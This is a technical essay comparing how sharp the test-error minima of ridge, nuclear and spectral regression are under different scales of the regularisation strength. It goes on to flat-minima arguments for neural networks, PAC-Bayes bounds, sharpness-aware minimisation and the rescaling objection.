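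The gap between the optimum and the best of n draws therefore shrinks like n^(−2/d*). This is 1/n² when d* = 1, as in Segert's rule, but when d* = 4 it takes four times as many draws to halve the gap. The gap depends on curvature through its geometric mean over the d* directions, so one very flat direction can make up for a sharp one.

Lourie and colleagues, unlike Segert, include noise in the scores. They assume that retraining with the same hyperparameters but a new random seed changes the score by a Gaussian amount with constant variance. From this they derive a formula for the distribution of scores from random search, and they tested the formula by training 1,024 randomly chosen configurations in each of three settings.

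| Model and task | Hyperparameters searched | Share of configurations that follow the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with 33 million parameters, language modelling | 6 | best 44% |
| DeBERTaV3, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | 5 | best 57% |
| ResNet18, image classification | 8 | best 34% |

In all three settings the formula stayed inside the 95% confidence band of the observed scores. Retraining ResNet18 128 times at each of eight quality levels tested the noise assumption. The scores were close to Gaussian for all but the worst configuration, and their spread became constant well before the region where the formula applies.

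The simple parabola works far better here than it did for ridge. The choice of scale may be one reason. They recommend sampling positive hyperparameters on a logarithmic scale, whereas Segert's rule uses α itself.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied how this surface changes as language models grow. The share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best score rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. The effective number of hyperparameters fell towards one, mostly because of the number of parameters and less because of the amount of data.

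The 2026 paper tried to recover a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and data. For small models, the result depended on the number of configurations tried per size. No law was visible with 4 or 16, an imprecise one was visible with 64, and only 256 gave an accurate one. This is good evidence that a short search gives poor results when few settings score well. It doesn't test the trade-off in Segert's argument, though, because the larger models had both the wider range of good settings and the lower loss.

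### Segert's simulations

Segert tested that trade-off by using three-fold cross-validation to choose α from the nine values above for each of the three estimators. The main simulation had 100 training examples, with 20, 40, 60 or 80 Gaussian features and the same correlation between every pair of features. Segert drew the true coefficients from a standard normal distribution, varied the noise level and the correlation, and generated 100 data sets for each combination. Segert then measured the test error on 5,000 new examples.

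Averaged over data sets, ridge and nuclear regression performed about equally well, and spectral regression did much worse. On individual data sets, however, nuclear regression was by far the most likely of the three to have the lowest error.

Both can be true because the share of wins counts a small win as much as a large one. If one estimator beat another by 1% on 70 data sets out of 100 and lost by 3% on the other 30, it would win most of the time and still be 0.2% worse on average. The share of wins is useful to someone who has one data set and only wants the better of two answers. For anyone who cares about the size of the errors, the average is the better measure, and on average nuclear regression had no clear advantage.

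Since both the coefficients and the noise are Gaussian, ridge regression with α = σ² has the lowest average test error of any estimator, for any feature matrix. So nuclear regression matched ridge on average only because cross-validation chose ridge's α badly.

The grid of candidate α values made that likely. The noise levels run from 0.5 to 3.5, so ridge's best α runs from 0.25 to 12.25, and the only candidates in that range are 0.56 and 10. At σ = 1.5 the best α is 2.25, which is about four times 0.56 and about a quarter of 10.

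These results are hard to connect to the depth and curvature tables for two reasons. First, the features have variance 1 in the simulation and 1/N in the theory, so with 100 examples, a noise level of 3.5 in the simulation corresponds to 0.35 in the tables, whose lowest noise level is 0.5. The simulations, as Segert describes them, don't test the cells where nuclear regression came within 1% of ridge. Second, tuning uses three folds, so each fit has only 66 or 67 examples for 80 features, and Segert's theorem doesn't cover spectral regression when there are more features than examples.

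### Nonlinear and real data

In a second simulation, Segert used a nonlinear target, a sum of cosines of ten input variables. The models were linear in random Fourier features, which are cosines with random frequencies that together can approximate any smooth function. Each setting again had 100 data sets of 100 training examples, and the number of features could exceed the number of examples. Cross-validated nuclear regression could again beat cross-validated ridge, and its advantage grew with the noise.

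This result is harder to explain by curvature. In the Gaussian model, more noise makes the ridge and nuclear curves more alike in both depth and flatness. Ridge's optimality also depends on the signal having no preferred direction, which may not hold for a smooth function of ten inputs. So nuclear regression might be better here even with the best α for each method, and Segert's comparison does not distinguish that from nuclear regression being easier to tune.

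Segert also used two real data sets. One covers the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, with 10 features, and the other covers 20,640 house prices in California, with 8. For each of 200 random splits, the models were trained on 300 examples and tested on the rest, with the same nine candidates for α. On both data sets, nuclear regression had the lowest error in clearly more splits than the other models. Its average error was also the lowest on the diabetes data and nearly the same as ridge's on the housing data.

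These results are encouraging for nuclear regression but are weak evidence about high-dimensional problems, since there are at least 30 examples per feature. The 200 diabetes splits are far from independent because each uses 300 of the same 442 patients for training. We can therefore infer little from the confidence intervals over splits about how the comparison would turn out with other patients.

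### Trying more values of α

If the rule of thumb holds, the advantage of a flat minimum should fade as the number of candidate α values grows. Segert checked this with 50 features, three noise levels and three correlations, raising the number of α values from 9 to 15, 20, 30 and 50 over the same range. This reduced the ratio between neighbouring values from 18 with 9 values to 1.6 with 50.

With a finer grid of candidates, ridge often improved greatly, and in some settings it overtook nuclear regression, which had won with few candidates. Much of the benefit of nuclear regression in the main simulation therefore seems to come from the coarse grid.

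Segert notes that a larger grid requires more computation and may overfit the cross-validation scores. For ridge, the extra computation is small, because once one has the eigenvectors of XᵀX, each additional α only requires new shrinkage factors. A finer grid is therefore an easier remedy than a different estimator in most linear problems. A flat error curve is more useful when each candidate requires training a large network.

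### Cross-validation with many examples

With enough data, the noise in the scores also stops mattering. Hastie and colleagues prove this for ridge regression with leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold contains a single example. They assume independent features of equal variance and a signal with no preferred direction, and let d and N grow together.

Leave-one-out sounds expensive, but for ridge it needs only one fit per α. The prediction error for example i, when the model has not seen it, equals its ordinary training error divided by 1 − Sᵢᵢ, where Sᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of

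S = X(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The entry Sᵢᵢ measures how strongly the label of example i influences the prediction for that example. Generalised cross-validation is a further shortcut that replaces each Sᵢᵢ with the average of these entries.

Hastie and colleagues show that the largest gap between the leave-one-out score and the test error plus σ² goes to zero over any closed range of positive α values. Ridge with the cross-validated α then reaches the same limiting error as ridge with the best α.

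*Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) extends this to true relationships that aren't exactly linear, provided that the nonlinear part becomes small as N grows. If the score curve is always within G of the true error curve, the chosen α has a true error at most 2G above the minimum, because its score is no higher than that of the best α and each of the two scores can be wrong by at most G. As G goes to zero, so does the excess error from tuning. This bound doesn't depend on curvature, so ridge's deeper minimum gives lower test error in the limit, however sharp it is.

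The limit is useful only if ordinary data sets are close to it. Shinkyu simulated data sets of 100 training examples and tried about 100 values of α, between a small negative number and 5. The table gives the average test errors for a linear target, after subtracting the noise variance of 1. The second column gives the error when the best α for each data set is chosen using the test data, so it is a lower bound on the error of any tuning method.

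| γ = d/N | Best α for each data set | Leave-one-out | Generalised cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| 0.5 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| 0.9 | 0.395 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| 1.1 | 0.394 | 0.496 | 0.528 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.365 | 0.364 |

Except near γ = 1, tuning adds about 0.02 to the test error, which is more than the 0.013 gap between the ridge and nuclear minima at γ = 0.4 and σ = β = 1. The two problems differ, since Shinkyu's true coefficients are all equal and the features are correlated. Still, the comparison suggests that the gap between the minima can be smaller than the loss from tuning at this sample size. Which method has the lower test error after tuning would then depend on how much nuclear regression loses on an equally fine grid, which Shinkyu did not measure.

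Segert's rule does not give the answer either, because curvature plays a different role when the grid is fine and the scores are noisy. Near the minimum, the noise adds a roughly straight line with a random slope g to the error curve. This moves the lowest point by g/κ² and raises the test error at the chosen α by g²/(2κ²). For a given slope, the test error therefore rises more when the minimum is flat, because the chosen α moves further. This is the one-dimensional version of the formula in the section on curvature over the weights, which multiplies the gradient noise by the inverse of the Hessian.

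The slope differs between estimators, however. If the predictions change slowly with α, so do the scores and their noise, and a flat error curve is usually a sign of such predictions. Whether nuclear regression loses more or less than ridge depends on the ratio g²/κ², not on the curvature alone.

### Score curves with more than one minimum

The theory above concerns the average error curve, which for ridge in the Gaussian model falls to a single minimum and then rises. The cross-validation curve for a single data set can look quite different.

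Stephenson, Frangella and colleagues (2021), in *Can we globally optimize cross-validation loss?*, found that the leave-one-out curve for ridge with fewer features than examples can have several local minima, even on ordinary data. They drew 400 random subsets of 50 wines each from a data set that relates the quality of 1,599 red wines to 11 chemical measurements, and 12 of the subsets gave curves with more than one minimum. One of these curves had two minima at very different values of α, with clearly different scores, and a downhill search from small α would have stopped at the worse one.

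Their second example used 2,938 records of life expectancy with 20 features. The curve for the full data set had a single minimum. After the common step of keeping only the leading principal components, the curve had several minima for many choices of the number of components.

For such a curve, the curvature at the chosen minimum describes only how much test error rises when the regularisation strength is slightly off. Choosing a strength in the wrong valley may raise test error much more, by an amount that this curvature doesn't predict.

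Stephenson and colleagues prove that a single minimum is guaranteed for large N if the eigenvalues of XᵀX are nearly equal, least squares fits reasonably well, and no single example has too much influence on its own prediction. Nearly equal eigenvalues require many more examples than features, so the guarantee is of little use when d is comparable to N. In most of their simulations, however, curves with several minima were rare even when the conditions failed. Curves with more than one minimum usually seem to have two, though Stephenson and colleagues did not study this systematically. A wide grid can find both minima, which is a reason not to narrow the range of α too early just to get a finer spacing.

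### When the new data differ from the training data

Cross-validation scores a model on held-out training examples, so it estimates the error curve for new data that resemble the training data. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) show how the best ridge α can change when the new data differ from the training data.

With fewer features than examples, the best α is always positive if the relationship between features and labels stays the same in the new data, but it can be negative if that relationship changes. A negative α makes ridge enlarge the least-squares coefficients instead of shrinking them, which can help if, for example, the true coefficients are larger in the new data. With more features than examples, a change in the features alone can make the best α negative, even if the training features are independent with equal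 variance.

More training data and a finer grid do not fix this, because the cross-validation scores converge to the error curve for the old data. The miss δ therefore stays the same size as N grows. If δ is small enough for the parabolic approximation to hold, it adds ½κ²δ² to the test error, where κ² is the curvature of the error curve for the new data. Cross-validation on the old data does not estimate this curvature.

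## How the scale of the regularisation strength decides which minimum is flatter

Segert compares the curvatures of test error curves plotted against α. Plotting the same errors against log α would change the curvature of every minimum but not its depth. In the example with γ = 0.4 and σ = β = 1, ridge regression has the sharpest of the three minima when the axis is α and the flattest when it is log α.

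### Curvature in log α

Let t = ln α and let F(t) = Err(eᵗ), the test error as a function of t.

1. By the chain rule, F′(t) = α Err′(α).
2. Differentiating again gives F″(t) = α Err′(α) + α² Err″(α).
3. At the minimum α*, Err′ is zero, so F″ = α*² Err″(α*).

At a minimum α*, the curvature of test error in log α is α*² times its curvature in α. The three minima lie at different α*, so switching to log α multiplies each curvature by a different factor.

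| Estimator | α at minimum | Curvature in α | Curvature in log α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.00 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Spectral | 1.67 | 0.042 | 0.117 |
| Nuclear | 2.30 | 0.037 | 0.193 |

The order reverses completely. This is a calculation from Segert's error formula, not a published finding.

Noise affects the comparison, so the next table gives curvature in log α at three noise levels, still with γ = 0.4 and β = 1.

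| σ | Ridge | Nuclear | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.193 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.088 | 0.148 | 0.079 |

Nuclear regression is the sharpest at all three levels, 1.7 to 2 times as sharp as ridge. Spectral regression becomes flatter than ridge at high noise, where it shrinks every coefficient nearly to zero. In the most extreme cell of Segert's tables, γ = 0.8 and σ = 2.5, spectral regression's κ is 87% below ridge's when measured in α and still about 40% below when measured in log α.

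### Two kinds of mistake in setting α

Curvature in α describes how test error responds when α is off by a fixed amount, and curvature in log α describes the response when it is off by a fixed percentage. The increases in test error below come from the exact curves and are measured from each estimator's own minimum.

| Mistake | Ridge | Nuclear | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the best α | +9% | +6% | +4% |
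| Subtract 1 from the best α | +203% | +13% | +22% |
| Double the best α | +9% | +17% | +9% |
| Halve the best α | +11% | +20% | +12% |

Adding 1 to each α raises ridge's test error most, partly because it doubles ridge's α but raises the nuclear α by less than half. Subtracting 1 sets ridge's α to 0, which turns it into least squares. When every α is off by the same factor, test error rises nearly twice as much for nuclear regression as for the others.

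This is because the shrinkage factors respond differently to the same percentage change in α. Raising α by 1% lowers the nuclear factor x/α by about 1% in every direction below the threshold, which at the minimum is 96% of them. The ridge factor x/(x + α) falls by only α/(x + α) per cent, which is 0.5% at an eigenvalue of 1, and the spectral factor falls by about 0.6%.

### What α means in each estimator

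In ridge and nuclear regression, α has the same unit as the eigenvalues of XᵀX, but in spectral regression it has no unit. Multiplying every feature by ten therefore multiplies the best α by 100 and divides the curvature in α by 10,000 for ridge and nuclear regression, but changes neither for spectral regression. Ridge's minimum is about twice as sharp as spectral regression's before this rescaling and about 4,500 times flatter after it. The curvatures in log α do not change, because multiplying α by 100 only shifts the curve sideways on a log scale.

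Researchers rarely know the right size of α in advance, so they usually search on a logarithmic scale. The standard scikit-learn routine for ridge regression with cross-validation, *RidgeCV*, tries 0.1, 1 and 10 by default. Segert's grid is also evenly spaced on this scale, with neighbouring values differing by a factor of about 18. Lourie and colleagues drew weight decay, the counterpart of the ridge penalty in neural networks, log-uniformly from 0.0001 to 1 for their small language model and from 0.000001 to 0.001 for their image classifier.

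Rokem and Kay (2020), in *Fractional ridge regression*, point out that no theory supports the log-spaced grid and that it wastes computation. They simulated 100 data points with either 5 or 100 correlated features. Their grid for α contained zero and 20 values from 0.0001 to about 316,000, each about three times the one before. Only a few of these values predicted nearly as well as the best one. Many of the others gave almost the same fit as least squares or shrank almost all the coefficients to zero.

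There is still a reason beyond habit to prefer log α for ridge. The odds of a shrinkage factor s are s/(1 − s), which for ridge equals x/α. A step in log α therefore shifts the log-odds of every ridge factor by the same amount, whatever the eigenvalue. The same is true of spectral regression, where the odds are 1/α. Lourie and colleagues suggest the log-odds scale for quantities confined to a fixed interval, such as shrinkage factors, so for these two estimators their advice leads to log α either way. Nuclear regression is different because many of its factors can equal 1, where the odds are infinite.

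### Scales that describe the fit

One could instead compare all three estimators by how strongly they shrink. A common choice of scale is the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly the fitted values respond to the labels. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows Bradley Efron in defining them as the sum of the covariances between each label and its fitted value, divided by σ². For Segert's estimators, this equals the sum of the shrinkage factors. Least squares with 15 features has 15 effective degrees of freedom, or 16 with an intercept. A model with 1,000 features and a very large penalty has about one, which comes from the intercept.

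Dividing by d gives the average shrinkage factor, which runs from 1 for least squares to 0 for the all-zero model. In the example, its value at the minimum is 0.45 for ridge, 0.43 for nuclear regression and 0.375 for spectral regression. The three best fits therefore differ less in overall shrinkage than in α, which is 1.00, 2.30 and 1.67 respectively.

Segert's bias limit C is another candidate. It uses a different norm for each estimator, so we have to divide each C by its largest useful value before comparing them.

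Rokem and Kay propose a third scale, the length of the ridge coefficient vector as a fraction of the length of the least-squares vector. They used it to predict responses to 10,000 images at 783,432 locations in one person's brain, where a single α would not suit every location. The best fraction was 0.15 at one location and 0.35 at another, where the model predicted better. These fractions are easier to compare than raw values of α. Their algorithm handles only ridge, but one can calculate the same fraction for the other two estimators.

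The curvature on any of these scales equals the curvature in α divided by the square of the rate at which the new quantity changes with α. The results for the example are below.

| Horizontal axis | Ridge | Nuclear | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.094 | **0.037** | 0.042 |
| log α | **0.094** | 0.193 | 0.117 |
| Effective degrees of freedom, divided by d | 1.93 | **1.23** | 2.13 |
| Bias limit C, divided by its largest useful value | 2.23 | **1.23** | 2.13 |
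| Length of coefficients relative to least squares | 2.32 | **1.47** | 2.13 |

Each row has its own unit, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Nuclear regression is the flattest on all three scales that describe the fit, so its flatness in α is not just an effect of its larger α. Ridge is the flattest only in log α, but people usually search on that scale.

The choice of scale can even determine whether test error has a minimum whose curvature can be measured. Guo and colleagues study forecasts of stock-market returns and prove that the best ridge penalty is infinite if the features have no predictive power. Test error then keeps falling as α grows, so it has no minimum at any finite α or log α. But the same curve has an ordinary minimum at zero when plotted against degrees of freedom. In the Gaussian model with β = 0, its curvature there is 2γσ² per squared unit of the average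 shrinkage factor. Guo and colleagues' forecasts stayed close to the historical average return over a wide range of penalties, as expected if nearly all of those penalties correspond to almost no degrees of freedom.

### Flatness relative to a search

None of these scales is correct in general. Someone tuning a model needs to know how likely the search is to find a good value. Lourie and colleagues measure this directly, as the share of the search distribution that scores within a margin ε of the best. Changing the scale relabels the values of α but doesn't change which are good or how often the search draws them, so the share stays the same.

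For a small ε, the share within ε of an estimator's own minimum is roughly

2q√(2ε)/κ,

where q is the density of the search distribution at the best α and κ is the square root of the curvature, measured on the same scale as q. In log α, both q and κ are α* times what they are in α, so the ratio does not depend on the scale. Curvature alone leaves out q, and a flat minimum in a region where the search rarely looks is of little use.

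Comparing estimators against a single target error is better, because the margin then also accounts for the depth of each minimum. Ridge has the lowest possible error in the example, 0.220. The table gives the share of draws with a test error of at most 0.24 or 0.26, for two ways of drawing α.

| Search and target error | Ridge | Nuclear | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform from 0.01 to 100, error ≤ 0.24 | 15% | 6% | 0% |
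| Log-uniform from 0.01 to 100, error ≤ 0.26 | 21% | 12% | 9% |
| Uniform from 0 to 10, error ≤ 0.24 | 15% | 13% | 0% |
| Uniform from 0 to 10, error ≤ 0.26 | 24% | 27% | 15% |

Ridge leads clearly in the log-uniform search. The uniform search puts 90% of its draws above α = 1, which favours nuclear regression and gives it a small lead at the looser target. At the stricter target, ridge leads in both searches because its minimum test error is further below 0.24.

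The chance of finding at least one good value in k independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of good values. With nine log-uniform draws and a target of 0.26, the chance is 88% for ridge, 68% for nuclear regression and 58% for spectral regression. These figures assume that we can identify the best draw, which noisy cross-validation scores do not guarantee.

A common rule for choosing α also relies on a set of acceptable values. Rokem and Kay describe how the glmnet package can report the strongest regularisation whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. The same values meet this condition whether the scale is α or log α, although a grid may sample them more or less densely.

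On a fine grid, the choice of scale also doesn't affect how much noisy scores raise the test error. In the previous section, a random slope g in the scores raised the test error by about g²/(2κ²). Switching to log α multiplies both g and κ by α*, so this increase stays the same. The choice of scale therefore matters mainly when a search tries few values, because it determines how those values are spread.

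### What remains of the claim about nuclear regression

Segert's claim is correct as stated. The nuclear minimum is flatter than ridge's as a function of α, so nuclear regression can have the lower test error if a search misses the best α by a similar absolute amount for both estimators. The claim does not extend to searches that miss by a similar factor. The rule of thumb for how much a miss raises test error has the same limit, because it is also based on the absolute difference in α.

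In Segert's defence, nuclear regression won most often on both simulated and real data even though the grid was log-spaced, so its practical success does not depend on searching evenly in α. Its minimum is also flat in degrees of freedom, which measure the fit more directly than α does, and this suggests that the effect is not only a matter of units. Segert explicitly did not recommend always using nuclear regression over ridge.

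The wins are good evidence that cross-validated nuclear regression can beat cross-validated ridge, but weak evidence that flatness is the reason. In the example, if a grid with Segert's spacing were placed at random along the log axis and the search used the exact test error of every candidate, the best value on the grid would have an average test error of about 0.25 for ridge and 0.28 for nuclear regression. A grid this coarse should therefore favour ridge, unless its particular values happen to suit nuclear regression or noise in the scores changes the result.

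The simulations also have much less noise than the example when both are in the same units, which could matter. With so little noise, least squares is close to the best possible fit unless d is close to N. Nuclear regression can therefore use an α far below its best value and still do no worse than a good least-squares fit. Ridge also approaches least squares at small α, but only gradually.

One could test these explanations by shifting the grid of α values in small steps and recording how often each estimator wins. If nuclear regression won only for some positions of the grid, its advantage would come from where the nine values fall. Segert's experiment with more values of α cannot settle this, because it changed both the spacing and the positions of the values.

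## Why flat minima are expected to help neural networks, and the rescaling objection

The training loss of a linear regression has the same curvature at every solution, so curvature cannot be used to rank them. In a neural network with more than one layer, curvature differs between minima. This allows the usual claim about flat minima, that among networks that fit the training data equally well, those around which the training loss rises slowly should make smaller errors on new data.

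### Flat regions need fewer bits

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the classic argument that flat minima help neural networks generalise in *Flat Minima* (1997). They define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and they argue that it corresponds to a simple network. They base this on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data.

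Flatness matters because it reduces the precision the weights need. Suppose a weight lies somewhere in a range of width 16, and we allow rounding to raise the training loss by at most 0.01. If the curvature is 8, the rounded weight must be within 0.05 of the exact one, so we divide the range into 160 cells of width 0.1 and need 7.3 bits to specify a cell. If the curvature is 0.08, an error of 0.5 is acceptable, so 16 cells, or 4 bits, are enough. Each time the curvature falls by a factor of four, the weight needs one fewer bit.

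A counting argument connects short descriptions to generalisation. Assume that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1.

1. At most 2ᵇ networks have a description of b bits.
2. For any one of them, the chance that its loss on new data exceeds its training loss by more than t is at most e^(−2Nt²), where N is the number of training examples.
3. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 2ᵇ networks is at most 2ᵇe^(−2Nt²).
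4. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for t gives t = √((b ln 2 + 3)/(2N)).

With 50,000 training examples, a network with a 10,000-bit description therefore has a generalisation gap of at most 0.26, with 95% probability. For 2,000 bits the limit is 0.12.

We have to fix the code before seeing the training data, since otherwise we could assign a short codeword to whichever network training produced. The code length depends on the weight's range as well as the curvature of the loss. If the weight could lie anywhere in a range of width 64, it would need two more bits, however flat the loss is.

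The total description length also has to be small. With 50,000 examples, the guarantee is below 1 only for descriptions shorter than about 144,000 bits. A million weights at 4 bits each would take 4 million bits, so in a network of that size most weights must need almost no bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) gives some evidence that networks do have short descriptions. It reports experiments in which deep networks compressed their training data even when the bits needed to describe their parameters were counted.

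### The shifted-loss picture

In a simpler and more common argument, the test loss (the average loss on new data) is a copy of the training loss shifted slightly sideways. The trained weights then sit a little to one side of the test loss's lowest point, which raises the test loss more in a narrow valley than in a wide one. *ZENITH* (Saha, 2026), a paper on setting the learning rate automatically, uses this argument to explain why larger learning rates led to flatter minima and higher test accuracy.

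If the test loss is shifted sideways by Δ from the training loss, the test loss at the trained weights is about ½ΔᵀHΔ above its minimum, where H is the Hessian. A shift of typical size c in every weight raises the test loss by about c²tr(H)/2. The conclusion that flat minima generalise better depends on the shift being the same size at sharp and flat minima, and Saha does not measure the shift.

The premise fails for least squares. In the earlier example with feature variances 100 and 1, the shift is ten times smaller in the sharp direction, so both directions add the same amount to the test error. If the shift were the same size in both directions, the sharp direction would add 100 times as much as the flat one. The training and test surfaces also differ in shape when d is comparable to N.

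The flat-minima picture works better when the shift is unrelated to the training sample. Suppose both true coefficients in the same example change by 0.1 after training. This adds 1 to the test error through the sharp direction and only 0.01 through the flat one. Researchers mostly apply the picture to the effects of a limited sample, although it is better suited to cases where the true relationship changes.

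### Adding noise to the weights

The PAC-Bayes framework (PAC for "probably approximately correct") gives a more careful argument that does not require the test loss to be a shifted copy of the training loss. It bounds a network's average test loss after random noise is added to its weights. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) used it in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* to work out what flatness can and cannot guarantee.

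Let w be the trained weights, and add independent Gaussian noise ν with standard deviation s to each of them (this s is not the shrinkage factor of earlier sections). Near a minimum,

training loss at w + ν ≈ training loss at w + ½νᵀHν.

The noise in different weights is independent, so νᵢνⱼ averages to zero when i ≠ j and to s² when i = j. The noise therefore raises the training loss by s²tr(H)/2 on average. Neyshabur and colleagues call this increase the expected sharpness.

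The noisy networks can still do worse on new data than on the training data. The following steps bound that gap, again for losses between 0 and 1.

1. Before seeing the data, choose a distribution over networks, called the prior. Here it is a Gaussian centred on some weights w₀, such as zero or the random starting point, with standard deviation s.
2. Take one network from the prior, and count its gap as zero if it does better on new data. Because the network does not depend on the data, large gaps are rare, and averaging exp(2(N − 1) × gap²) over training sets gives at most N.
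3. The same limit holds after averaging over the prior. For at least 95% of training sets, the prior average is therefore at most 20N.
4. Training moves the centre of the Gaussian from w₀ to w. The average of any quantity Z under the new Gaussian is at most the logarithm of the prior average of e^Z, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Gaussians, a measure of how different they are.
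5. For Gaussians with the same spread, this divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²).

Taking Z = 2(N − 1) × gap² and then a square root limits the average gap. Adding the loss increase from the noise gives

test loss of the noisy network ≲ training loss + s²tr(H)/2 + √[(‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²) + ln(20N)) / (2(N − 1))].

Neyshabur and colleagues use w₀ = 0 and larger constants, but their version has the same two terms. The middle term falls as the minimum gets flatter, and the last term grows with the distance from the prior.

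### Why flatness counts only together with distance

The noise level s is ours to choose, and it affects the two terms in opposite ways. More noise raises the training loss but makes the trained Gaussian harder to distinguish from the prior. Ignoring the logarithm, the best choice is s³ = ‖w − w₀‖²ᐟ²/(2 tr(H)√N), where the numerator is simply the distance ‖w − w₀‖, and the limit on the gap becomes

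1.5 × (tr(H) × ‖w − w₀‖²/(4N))^(1/3).

Only the product of the trace and the squared distance matters. The table applies this to three hypothetical networks that all fit 50,000 training examples perfectly.

| tr(H) | Distance from prior | Best s | Loss increase from noise | Distance term | Limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
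| 10 | 40 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

When training moves two networks the same distance, the flatter one has the better guarantee. But the last network has a worse guarantee than the first, even though it is ten times flatter, because training moved it four times as far. In the description-length argument, this distance corresponds to the range in which the weight might lie.

The bound applies to noisy networks on average, and extending it to the trained network itself requires an extra assumption. We must also choose s from a list fixed in advance, which adds a small logarithmic term. More importantly, the bound is only an upper limit, so a low value guarantees a small gap but a high value does not imply a large one. It therefore gives no reason to expect a sharp minimum to generalise badly.

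Neyshabur and colleagues found that, measured by sharpness alone, small networks trained on random labels could even appear flatter than those trained on true labels. They recommend plotting the expected sharpness against the distance term as s varies, instead of adding the two, because the constants in the bound are too loose to set their relative weights.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flat minima are desirable, a training algorithm can search for them directly. Pierre Foret, Neyshabur and two colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2020. It minimises the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, often with a penalty on the size of the weights. Finding that highest loss exactly would take a lot of computation, so SAM approximates it by taking one step uphill from the current weights.

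1. Compute the gradient g of the training loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient g′ at this new point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary descent step using g′ instead of g.

Each update takes two gradient calculations, so training takes about twice as long. The radius ρ is also one more setting to tune.

For small ρ, g′ is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, and the second term is ρ times the gradient of ‖g‖. SAM therefore favours flat regions because it approximately minimises the training loss plus ρ times its steepness, ‖g‖.

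For example, a network with two weights and no activation function predicts w₁w₂x for an input x. After a suitable scaling of the data, its training loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)² plus a constant. At the weights (2, 0.6), the squared term is 0.04 and the gradient is (0.24, 0.80). An uphill step of length ρ = 0.1 leads to about (2.03, 0.70), where the squared term is 0.17 and the gradient is (0.57, 1.67). A descent step from the original weights, using this second gradient and a learning rate of 0.01, ends at (1.994, 0.583).

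The step reduces w₁² − w₂² from 3.640 to 3.637, whereas an ordinary gradient step leaves it at 3.640. *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) shows that gradient descent with very small steps does not change this difference. SAM shrinks it at every small step, on either side of the valley, and so moves towards minima where the two weights are equal in size.

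These are the flattest minima of this network. But every minimum satisfies w₁w₂ = 1, so they all give the prediction x. Here SAM finds a flatter minimum without changing the learned function.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this observation into a general objection. At a minimum of the two-weight network, the Hessian is

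2 × [[w₂², 1], [1, w₁²]],

with eigenvalues 0 and 2(w₁² + w₂²). The top curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Both networks compute the same function and have the same test error. At (100, 0.01) the curvature is about 20,000, and there is no upper limit.

Practical networks can be rescaled in the same way. The common ReLU activation function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so multiplying its input by a positive number a also multiplies its output by a. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by a and dividing those of the next by a therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. However, it divides the curvature within the first layer by a² and multiplies the curvature within the second by a².

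Dinh and colleagues use such rescalings against each common definition of flatness.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define flatness by the volume of the region where the loss stays low. In the two-weight network, the loss is below 0.01 in a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 that is 0.2/w₁ wide at each w₁. The strip's area between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = A is 0.2 ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, apart from those where a layer is entirely zero, so these minima are all equally flat by this measure.

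Rescaling can turn any minimum with a non-zero Hessian into one that computes the same function but whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large trace and largest eigenvalue. Counting the sharp directions does not avoid this problem, because in deeper networks rescaling can make all the non-zero eigenvalues large at once, except for at most as many as there are weights in the smallest layer.

SAM tries to reduce the highest loss near the current weights, and this measure has the same problem. Within a distance of 0.1 of (1, 1), the loss of the two-weight network reaches only 0.02. Moving the same distance from (10, 0.1) can set the second weight to zero, which makes the network always predict zero and gives a loss of 1.

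The shifted-loss picture breaks down in the same way. Suppose the best slope for new data is 1.1 instead of 1, so that the test loss is (w₁w₂ − 1.1)². The test loss is 0.01 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The curvature is 50 times larger at (10, 0.1), but the nearest minimum of the test loss is only 0.01 away, compared with 0.07 from (1, 1), so the squared distance is smaller by the same factor.

Dinh and colleagues extend the objection from rescaling to any smooth change of variables that leaves the set of functions unchanged, since such a change can turn a sharp minimum into a flat one, or the reverse. Replacing α with log α reversed the order of ridge and nuclear regression in the same way. Flatness with respect to the inputs, meaning how little the prediction changes with x, has the same problem because it depends on the units of x.

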